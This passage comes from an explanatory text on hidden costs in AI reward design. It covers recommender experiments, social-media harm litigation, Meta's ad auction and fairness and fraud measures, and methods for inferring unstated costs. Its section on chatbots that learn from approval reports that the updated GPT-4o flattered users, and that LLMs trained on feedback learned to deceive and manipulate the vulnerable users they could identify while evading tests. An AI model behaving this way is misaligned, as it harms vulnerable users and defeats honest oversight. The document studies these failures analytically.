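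The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking system added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder videos. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most about one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical day's feed. Everyone else had the standard ranking. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group.

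About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. The late-night effect shrank after the bonus ended but was still 3.6% in the eighth week. For people who saw a reminder only because of the campaign, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%.

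Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the recommender learned from the campaign. Its ranking score combines predictions of viewing time, likes and shares, weighted to reflect the platform's business goals. A viewer who enjoyed a celebrity's reminder gave the system evidence that similar videos would keep them watching. Afterwards, the system recommended relatively more videos about games, anime and sport, which tend to appear in the feeds of people who like celebrity videos, and relatively fewer about books and cars. Users also watched a larger share of what it recommended.

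Luo and colleagues infer this learning from the feeds and did not observe the ranking model change, and some of their evidence is weak. The share of celebrity videos in the feed was only 0.6% higher in relative terms after the campaign, which seems too small to easily explain weeks of extra viewing. Users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos appeared to respond most, as the theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The reminders might also have advertised the platform in general, but viewing of live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change.

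The increase in late-night use is much better established than its explanation, because the increase was measured by randomly assigning users. As expected, users who never opened the app at night showed no effect. If the recommender did learn from the treatment group, some of what it learned may also have affected the control group, so the true effect could be larger than the measured one.

The campaign would have looked like a success if the company had judged it by how many people saw a reminder. Late-night use is a better proxy because it responds to the feed's actual behaviour, and subtracting it from the reward would at least penalise the recommender for exploiting what it had learned. But it is still a proxy for lost sleep, which the experiment did not measure. A night-shift worker who watches videos at 3 a.m. may not be losing any sleep.

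A one-day trial could have measured how people respond to a reminder, but it would have been too short to show how the recommender adapts to their responses. A team that tests a cost proxy should therefore let the system keep learning for several weeks and then measure the harm again.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seem to offer an easy way to measure whether a chatbot helped or harmed a user. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal based on these ratings. The model became sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three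 days after its release.

OpenAI thought that each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings were part of the cause, though the company could not separate their effect from that of the other changes. The weighting problem arises here too, because no one could tell from the ratings how much influence they could have before they overrode the main signal.

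Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and users in small live tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. User approval could not reveal the problem because users approved of the harmful behaviour. An independent proxy for the harm would have to come from something other than the user's immediate reaction, such as a trained reviewer's judgment or the same user's judgment a week later.

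*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a model optimises approval for longer. The researchers trained language models on feedback from simulated users who asked for emotional support, help with bookings, advice about their habits, or answers to political questions. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded this behaviour. For example, a model might encourage a user to continue a harmful habit, or claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

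In some experiments, only 2% of the users could be manipulated in this way. The models learned to recognise these users from their messages and behaved normally with everyone else. Suppose a manipulative answer raises the rating by 2 points with vulnerable users and lowers it by 3 points with the rest. Manipulating everyone would lower the average rating by 2.9 points, but manipulating only the vulnerable 2% would raise it by 0.04. Training therefore favours a policy that can tell the two groups apart.

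Such behaviour is hard to find by looking at averages or reading conversations at random. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users, and otherwise would typically see two or three. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. They also tried mixing in safety training and using another language model to filter out harmful answers. These measures helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation.

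The users in these experiments were also language models, so the results do not show how common such people are or how strongly they would reward manipulation. But they do show that a few such users are enough for a model to learn the behaviour in training. A team that relies on user ratings should therefore check separately on the people most likely to be harmed, using more evidence than those people's own ratings.

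### Harm established in court

In 2026, courts examined harms that social-media companies had left out of their engagement measures. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the first case to reach a verdict in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, Kaley, was 20 and had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. On 25 March, the jury found Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, with Meta to pay 70% of the total. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

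The jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her depression and anxiety, and whether the apps' design was defective and had caused her distress. They did not have to decide whether the apps had created her conditions. Meta and Google pointed to medical records of abuse at home and said her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. They also argued that no scientific proof links social media to mental illness. Meta said teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on a single app.

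Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked the jury why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. He was treating continued use as evidence of benefit, as developers do when they train a system on engagement alone. That assumption may hold for many users, but continued use doesn't show whether people enjoy a product or use it compulsively, which was the issue in the trial.

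A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case mainly about honesty and protection from sexual predators. The jury found that Meta had misrepresented the safety of its apps and exposed young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August, a judge ruled that the company had contributed to the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay a further $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

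These legal findings concern particular claims, and the Los Angeles one concerns a single person, so they do not measure the average harm a feed does to its users. Experiments can measure it, though so far mostly for adults. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, asked roughly 35,000 people to stop using one of the apps before the 2020 election. People who stopped for six weeks improved more than those who stopped for one week on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

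Those effects are small, but an average effect can be small even if a few people are severely harmed. If an app lowered the mood of 2% of its users by 3 standard deviations and did not affect the rest, the average effect would be 0.06 standard deviations. The experiments therefore neither confirm nor contradict the verdict. They also provide little evidence about the effects on a child who uses an app for hours a day from the age of 6.

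There has not yet been a second verdict on these questions in Los Angeles. Two teenagers were due to take similar claims to trial in the autumn against Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both, one of them after jury selection had begun. Snap then settled too, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, but none of these settlements is a finding that the apps caused harm.

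The largest settlement came in August, when Meta ended a trial brought by several states and resolved claims by more than 50 attorneys general. The states put the total at up to $17 billion, of which about $12 billion is guaranteed and the rest depends on rival platforms accepting similar terms. At the trial, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that the company had focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their mental well-being (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026).

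The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which also needs a parent to lift it
- no notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours
- no display of the number of likes, and the option of a feed without personalised recommendations.

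If rivals accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) confirms that a judge has approved the agreement and adds that direct messages are exempt from the time limits and the school-hours mute.

These terms limit hours of use, a proxy for harm, so the states did not have to choose a weight for that proxy. Hours on Instagram can still fall without reducing the harm, because a teenager who reaches the limit can open another app, as Meta itself points out in urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. An independent auditor will check that Meta carries out the terms, but Bansal and Hendrix quote a researcher who expects the states to have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Outsiders may therefore never learn from the audits whether the limits improved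 anyone's sleep. Unless a teenager or parent chooses the feed without personalised recommendations, a system trained to hold attention can still select what the teenager sees during the two permitted hours.

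## Adding a limit once the harm is measured: evidence from ad delivery

Meta has changed how it ranks ads in response to two measured harms: unequal access to housing ads, and fraud. Limits on hours of use, by contrast, do not change a platform's ranking.

### How the auction ranks ads

Each time Facebook or Instagram has space to show a user an ad, software runs an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for ranking them:

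total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score is a rating of the ad's content. Advertisers generally provide only a budget, and Meta's software sets the bid for each user.

Suppose an ad for a flat bids $2 per click and has a quality score of 0.01. If the predicted chance of a click is 3% for one user and 2% for another, the ad is worth 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07 for the first user and 0.05 for the second. Against a shoe ad worth 0.06 for both, the flat ad would win only the first auction, so a difference of one percentage point decides who sees it. If predictions differ this way between men and women, the ad could be shown mostly to one sex even though the advertiser asked for both.

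The formula has no term for the person who never hears about the flat, or for the money a user loses to a fraudulent ad. A fraudster who makes a large profit from each victim can also afford a high bid.

### Measuring who sees an ad

In 2016, ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) studied what happens after the advertiser has chosen an audience. They bought ads with inclusive targeting and measured who saw them. Facebook still delivered some ads disproportionately to one race or gender. An ad's content and budget each contributed significantly to this skew. Budget can matter because advertisers compete harder for some users, so an ad with a small budget may reach mostly the users who are cheaper to advertise to.

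A job ad may reach more men than women because more men hold the licence the job requires, so a skewed audience doesn't prove discrimination. To rule out this explanation, later audits advertised pairs of comparable opportunities, such as two jobs with the same requirements, to the same audience at the same time. If one ad reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, a difference in qualifications can't explain the gap. According to Imana and colleagues, these audits found skews in employment and education ads that may break anti-discrimination law.

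### The Variance Reduction System

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta over housing ads, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and stopped using its Special Ad Audience tool to find audiences for housing ads. It also built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the people who see an ad more closely resemble the people eligible to see it. Meta did not admit the allegations.

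VRS compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions (showings) that users in the target audience received in the past 30 days, from any advertiser. The delivery ratio is the group's share of this ad's impressions. The settlement defines variance, differently from statisticians, as

½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

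If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but men receive 40% of the ad's impressions and women 60%, the variance is 10%, because a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratio.

Users report their own gender, but Meta keeps no record of their race, so it estimates race from surname and zip code. It adds random noise to the group totals to protect privacy. The race estimates can be wrong about many individuals and still give a usable group total, as long as the errors are not all in the same direction.

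When an ad's audience drifts from the eligible ratio, VRS applies a multiplier that raises or lowers the ad's bid in particular auctions. In the flat example, a multiplier of 1.3 for the second user would raise the ad's value to 0.062, enough to beat the shoe ad. A machine-learning model determines the direction from the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but it doesn't receive the user's race or gender. The multiplier works much like λ in constrained reinforcement learning.

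The settlement requires low variance for a set share of housing ads, not for every ad. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Limit on variance | Required share of ads | Achieved share |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
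| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all of these targets, and the similar ones for ads with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta pays to review the system, recalculated the results from Meta's totals and got the same figures. This confirmed the arithmetic but not the totals. Guidehouse had no user-level data from the period, so it tested the earlier steps of the calculation on artificial data.

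### What an outside test found

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's help. Advertisers turn the system on by labelling an ad as housing, so the researchers ran each ad twice, once with that label and once without. They used ads for golf, a hair product, colleges and other things besides housing, because Meta can reject an unlabelled housing ad. Each run lasted 24 hours and had a $20 budget. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and White men and women.

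In all 18 tests of race, variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. Delivery by gender was usually balanced even without VRS. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with VRS switched on. Those ads therefore look close to the target partly because the target was estimated from them. But delivery did change substantially, with the share of Black users among those shown the hair-product ad falling from 60–65% to about 44%.

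Ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both of the groups compared saw less of it. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because the gap between the groups shrinks without either gaining access.

They then split the budget equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women, with a separate campaign for each. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in each group than VRS for the same money. The extra cost of VRS therefore seems to come from its design rather than from the aim of balanced delivery. Most advertisers do not know their audience's race, so Meta would have to split the budget for them.

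The settlement's measure also has gaps. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. Small and large ads also count equally. The rules allow 19% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions to miss the 10% limit for race, and in a sample of US political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues show that the targets would permit Meta to favour its large advertisers in this way, but not that it did so. Ebadolahi (2025) adds in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that VRS does not cover other grounds for discrimination, such as disability and national origin.

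Meta voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as an employment or credit ad, 55–60% of the users who saw it were still Black, close to the share without VRS. They tested only one ad, on three audiences, but this suggests that the legal targets mattered more than having the system.

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to a U.S. Department of Justice letter to the court. It is unclear whether Meta still runs VRS. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) reports that the Netherlands' human rights institute found that Meta discriminates by gender when it delivers job ads.

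### Scam ads that Meta had already counted

Meta itself did much of the work of measuring fraud. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces a November 2025 article on the company's internal documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It also estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and that it earned about $7 billion a year from them.

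Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, the company banned an advertiser only if that probability was at least 95%. Meta made likely fraudsters below the threshold pay more to win an auction, which it called penalty bids. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that scam reports fell in the months after penalty bids were introduced, and that ad revenue fell slightly.

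In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's total revenue, or about $135 million. At $7 billion a year, ads with clear signs of fraud would bring in about $3.5 billion in six months, so the team could have cut off less than 4% of that income, even if it never blocked an honest advertiser by mistake. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

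The documents also say that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta personalises ads according to users' interests. This can happen through the auction formula. If a click raises the estimated action rate for similar ads from 2% to 4%, a $2 bid adds 0.08 to the ad's total value instead of 0.04. Someone who is easily deceived therefore becomes a more valuable target. Similarly, some chatbots trained on approval learned to single out the users they could manipulate.

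Stone said the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was too high because it included many legitimate ads, but he did not give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That is encouraging, but reports are a weak measure of harm if users don't expect the company to act on them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages.

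A second Reuters article, from December 2025, suggests that stricter enforcement worked while it lasted. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut banned ads' share of the company's Chinese ad revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. The company said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. There was no comparison group, but the share fell and rose again within about a year, which makes coincidence less likely.

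The legal consequences are still unsettled. In June, a federal judge dismissed one suit over fraudsters' Facebook ads (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). In September, three Americans filed a class action alleging that Meta helped create, place and target fraudulent cryptocurrency ads (Kitson, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*, 2026). In another case that month, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise to keep users from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

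### Constraint, price or threshold

The housing settlement used a constraint, so nobody had to decide how much hearing about a flat was worth. But a system can satisfy a constraint in any way the measure allows, including by showing an ad to fewer people. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead of impressions and adding a rule that total impressions must not fall. Meta's 0.15% figure, if it worked as the documents describe, was also a constraint, but it limited the revenue lost by protecting users, not the harm to them.

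Penalty bids put a price on harm, and they work only if that price is high enough. Suppose one in every 10,000 showings of a fraudulent ad costs a user $2,000, an average of $0.20 per showing. If the advertiser has a 60% chance of being a fraudster, the expected harm is $0.12 per showing. Deducting that from an ad worth 0.08 in the auction leaves −0.04, so the ad should not run. Deducting only 0.01 leaves 0.07, and the ad still beats the shoe ad.

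The money from penalty bids goes to Meta, not to the victims. The company sells fewer scam ads but earns more from each one it sells. A team that trains its system on revenue should leave the penalty revenue out of the reward, or the system will be rewarded for showing the ads that the penalty is meant to discourage.

A removal threshold is easy to explain, but it does nothing about advertisers just below it. Suppose a platform flags 1,000 advertisers, its fraud estimates are accurate, and every fraudster does equal harm. Fifty advertisers have a 97% chance of being fraudsters, 150 have an 80% chance, 300 a 50% chance and 500 a 20% chance. The expected number of fraudsters is 48.5 + 120 + 150 + 100 = 418.5.

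| Ban at or above | Fraudsters banned | Honest advertisers banned | Expected harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48.5 | 1.5 | 88% |
| 80% | 168.5 | 31.5 | 60% |
| 50% | 318.5 | 181.5 | 24% |

The 95% threshold hardly ever bans an honest advertiser, but it lets through 88% of the expected harm because most fraudsters score below it. If penalty bids then halved the harm from the remaining advertisers, 44% of the original harm would still get through.

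The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let H be the harm a fraudster would do and B the cost of banning an honest advertiser. With a fraud probability of p, a ban prevents an expected harm of pH and has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, so it is worthwhile when

p > B/(B + H).

A 95% threshold is right only if B, the harm of banning an honest advertiser, is 19 times H, the harm of leaving a fraudulent one active. A ban could ruin a small honest business, so B may well be large, but 19 times is hard to defend when the advertiser may be taking people's savings. The documents suggest that revenue mattered too. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some large accounts stayed active with more than 500 strikes.

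### Who paid to find out

No one could have detected either harm from the auction's own records. To measure skewed delivery, researchers had to add information about race, which they took from public voter records. The 36 pairs of ads in the main VRS experiment cost about $1,440 at $20 an ad, not counting the researchers' time. Grants from the US National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation helped fund the work.

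Meta's own staff estimated the harm from scams, and the public learned the figures only when Reuters saw the company's documents. Police in Singapore also sent Meta 146 examples of scams, but Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. A count of rule violations would therefore have missed most of what the police considered fraud, including ads for fake concert tickets.

Anyone with $20 can test who sees an ad, but checking whether a 95% threshold is reasonable requires the fraud scores of the advertisers below it. Meta holds those scores, so an outside evaluator would need the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand them.

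## Inferring the cost from human behaviour and prior knowledge

A team that cannot measure a harm may still find evidence of it in people's behaviour. A driver who slows down beside a puddle gives up a few seconds of travel time, which suggests that splashing pedestrians does harm. Unlike a sleep diary, this kind of evidence does not require anyone to label anything.

Bayes' rule describes how much such evidence should change a belief:

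new odds = old odds × P(evidence if people mind the effect) / P(evidence if they do not).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence is equally likely either way and we learn nothing from it. A builder can look for evidence in the reward the designer wrote, the current state of the world, experts' behaviour, and language models' general knowledge.

### The designer's reward as evidence

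A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants only in those situations. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests the robot on maps of dirt and grass, and never considers that it might meet lava.

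The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in their tests. If R is the written reward and U the true objective, then

P(R | U) ∝ exp(β × expected true value of the behaviour that R produces in the tests),

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every candidate U. The test maps contain no lava, so an objective that penalises lava heavily and one that ignores it give every path on those maps the same score. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It becomes more certain about grass and dirt, because the tests included them.

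The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point. The direct path takes 5 steps, 2 of them on lava, and a detour around the lava takes 9. The robot assigns equal probability to a lava cell being worth −10, 0 or +10 points. Lava is then worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises its expected score takes the direct path, which has an expected score of −5, compared with −9 for the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path with the best worst case. The direct path could score −25, so the robot takes the detour.

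In the experiments, 5% of the cells on the new maps were lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This was also true when the robots had no lava detector, only 50 sensor readings for each cell, and the engineer had fitted the reward directly to those readings. All methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the robots that took the reward literally. Inverse reward design did worse because its inference had to use the classified terrain, and the classes are not a weighted sum of the sensor readings. In a later paper, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them as separate pieces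 of evidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises. If the unfamiliar cells in the example had been gold worth 10 points each, the direct path would have scored +15, 24 points more than the detour.

Hidden costs raise a more serious problem, because the harm may have been present in the tests without anyone noticing. Suppose a company had to choose between a reward that leads to feed B, worth 11, and one that leads to feed C, worth 15 if harmless and 6 if harmful, and it chose the second. With β = 1, a designer who knew the true values would choose the second reward 98% of the time if feed C were harmless and 0.7% of the time if it were harmful. Inverse reward design therefore multiplies the odds that feed C is harmless by about 147. But the company could not see any harm, so it would probably have made the same choice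 either way. The method helps with situations that the designer never tested, but it can be badly misleading about harms that were present in the tests but that nobody recorded.

### What people have already arranged

A second source of evidence is the state of the world before the system starts work. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) argues that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can learn what they care about from those surroundings.

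Suppose a robot enters a room with an intact vase in the middle, and knows that someone has crossed the room four times. A person who didn't care about the vase would break it half the time on each crossing, so it would survive all four with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. A person who cared would always walk round it, so an intact vase is 16 times as likely if the person cares. If the robot initially considered both possibilities equally likely, the probability that the person cares is now 16/17, or about 94%.

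The result depends on how often the person had a chance to break the vase. If the robot assigns a 50% probability to nobody ever having crossed the room, an indifferent person would leave the vase intact with probability 53%, and the probability that the person cares about it is only 65%. The calculation also doesn't show how much the person values the vase, because someone who would be mildly annoyed to lose it and someone who would be heartbroken might both walk round it every time.

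Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, does this for many features at once. It considers every path that a person, Alice, could have taken to produce the present state s₀, and looks for the preferences θ that maximise

P(s₀ | θ) = sum over all past paths ending in s₀ of P(path | θ).

The method assumes that Alice usually chooses good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot then adds the inferred preferences to its task reward, with a weight that the researchers tuned.

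In tests of the algorithm in small grid rooms, the robot avoided a vase and a moving toy train that its task reward ignored. A robot penalised for any change in the room's features broke the train to stop it moving. In another room, one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running, so the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. The robot then put the remaining battery in the train, although using a battery is irreversible. Allowing changes that people want is an advantage over penalising every change.

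The algorithm failed when the vase was on the robot's path but nowhere near any path that Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the researchers removed the information about where Alice had started, the algorithm considered paths on which she could have broken the vase, and the robot avoided it. If the algorithm assumed that Alice had been active for much longer than she had, it still learned what not to break, but it inferred that she cared little about apples because she had collected only two.

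These rooms were simple, and the researchers gave the algorithm the rules of each room and a list of features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced much of this information with learned models. Its algorithm reproduced a particular skill of a simulated robot from a single state. This is progress towards realistic settings, though copying a skill doesn't test whether the algorithm avoids harm.

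If a user has kept a folder of photographs through ten years of clearing out the disk, a coding agent has good evidence that the user wants to keep it. The current state is much weaker evidence of what people want when the system itself has been causing the harm. If a feed already makes teenagers sleep badly, how much they sleep now does not show how much they want to sleep.

A related proposal, *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, would have an agent learn which side effects are acceptable from what usually happens in similar situations. People usually eat the sushi they order, for instance, and rarely leave precious vases on conveyor belts. According to the proposal, the first version would be far too cautious. A highly skilled AI surgeon, for example, might hurt patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level.

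### Rewards that experts give up

People also reveal a cost when they pass up a reward they could easily have had. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for rules that would explain these choices. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Train a policy to maximise the known reward under the rules found so far.
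2. Compare its behaviour with the experts' demonstrations.
3. Forbid something that the policy does and the experts avoid, then train again.

The procedure stops when the policy behaves like the experts. Most of these methods assume that the reward is known, because otherwise many combinations of reward and rules would explain the same demonstrations. That assumption seems to suit our problem, where R is always visible, but the methods also require that the experts were trying to earn R. A human editor who leaves out a lurid video may not have been trying to maximise watch time, so the choice need not reveal a hidden cost.

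Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to choose between possible rules. In their model, the probability of a path is proportional to e^(reward of the path). Suppose a rule would forbid paths that people would otherwise take with total probability p. If none of N independent demonstrations breaks the rule, adding it multiplies their probability by

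(1/(1 − p))^N.

For example, drivers who cared only about travel time might speed through the puddles 60% of the time. If ten drivers all slow down, a rule against splashing makes their behaviour about 9,500 times as likely. For a rule against something they would have done only 1% of the time, the factor is only about 1.1. The method can therefore find a rule only if people would have been tempted to break it. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulated grids, it missed a banned diagonal move that agents would almost never have chosen.

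They also analysed recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. The reward, which favoured short routes, came from recordings of people crossing the empty space. The method marked part of the obstacle as forbidden, but also three places outside it. With a less strict stopping rule, it might have found more of the obstacle but also added more false restrictions. Without any stopping rule, the best explanation would forbid everything the volunteers had not done.

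Scobee and Sastry's method rejects any rule that a single demonstration breaks, so one careless driver could prevent it from inferring the rule against splashing. Other methods in the survey allow occasional violations and limit the average cost instead.

Even a rule that fits perfectly may not transfer to another system. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that these methods can learn which states make failure inevitable for the expert, when the designer wanted to know which states are failures in themselves. For example, a car heading for a tree at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. A careful driver never gets closer than that at full speed, so the method learns to forbid being within 40 metres of the tree at that speed, not just hitting it. A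 car with brakes twice as strong needs only 20 metres, so this rule would make it too cautious. A rule learned from the better car would let the worse one get too close to the tree to stop.

Collecting examples of violations can be dangerous. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. Its program learns how the robot moves, then generates small changes to each demonstration that would have earned more reward. Since the expert could have made these changes but did not, the program treats them as examples of forbidden behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, it produced safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from a fixed data set, and it needed less data. If the expert had overlooked a better route, the program would still wrongly treat that route as forbidden.

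### Common sense from language models

Language models have learned what people value and complain about from a huge amount of text, so a team can ask one which side effects people would mind. The answer can serve as the prior odds in Bayes' rule. If a model gives a 90% chance that the owner cares about the vase, the prior odds are 9 to 1. The four crossings raise them to 144 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

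Researchers have used prior knowledge at several points in training. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* uses a language model to turn a description of the danger into a short program that returns 1 for an unsafe situation and 0 for a safe one. The prompt includes an instruction to be slightly conservative and count near misses as unsafe. This method cannot find a harm that nobody has thought to describe.

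*LCO* (2026) instead uses a language model to read the record of an agent's actions and judge whether the agent tried methods that people would implicitly expect it to avoid, even if the attempts failed. This could reveal harms that the designer did not list.

A model can also combine its general knowledge with the behaviour of a particular person. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a model watches demonstrations and, before planning, writes down the preference behind them, such as peeling apples before serving them. A user could read and correct such a sentence much more easily than the weights of a neural network. In an earlier experiment, *PREDICT* (2024), an agent learned which colours and shapes of object a user liked. It performed 66.2% better when it inferred preferences in words than when it directly copied the user's actions.

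*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tested leading models on tasks whose users had left important requirements unstated, and found substantial room for improvement. The agents could not ask the user for clarification, so the results may understate how well they would do in practice. The researchers also used their own views to decide which unstated requirements counted, and people from other cultures or age groups might expect something else.

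An agent that knows about a side effect may still cause it. Çağatan and Zhao ran language-model agents on the grid where a box blocks the short path. The agents averaged 32.3 points on the observed reward but 22.8 on the hidden performance function. A box trapped in a corner loses 10 points, so the 9.5-point gap suggests that they trapped it almost every time. Agents may not apply much common sense to a box in a grid, though. Gallego built text versions of such problems, including a database migration and a software deployment, where ordinary working knowledge should be more useful.

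*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) warns that a model can also write a cost function that sounds sensible but is wrong. The paper puts the price of one GPT-4 call at 1 to 10 cents, so checking a billion recommendations a day would cost at least $10 million daily. Cheaper models reduce this, but a large platform would probably still have a model write the cost function once or train a small network to imitate the model's judgments. Any mistake in the function or the network would then affect every recommendation.

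### Many explanations for the same behaviour

A teenager watches videos on a feed until 3 a.m. She may enjoy them more than sleep, or she may want to sleep but be unable to stop. Her behaviour fits both explanations, but they imply opposite conclusions about whether the feed harms her.

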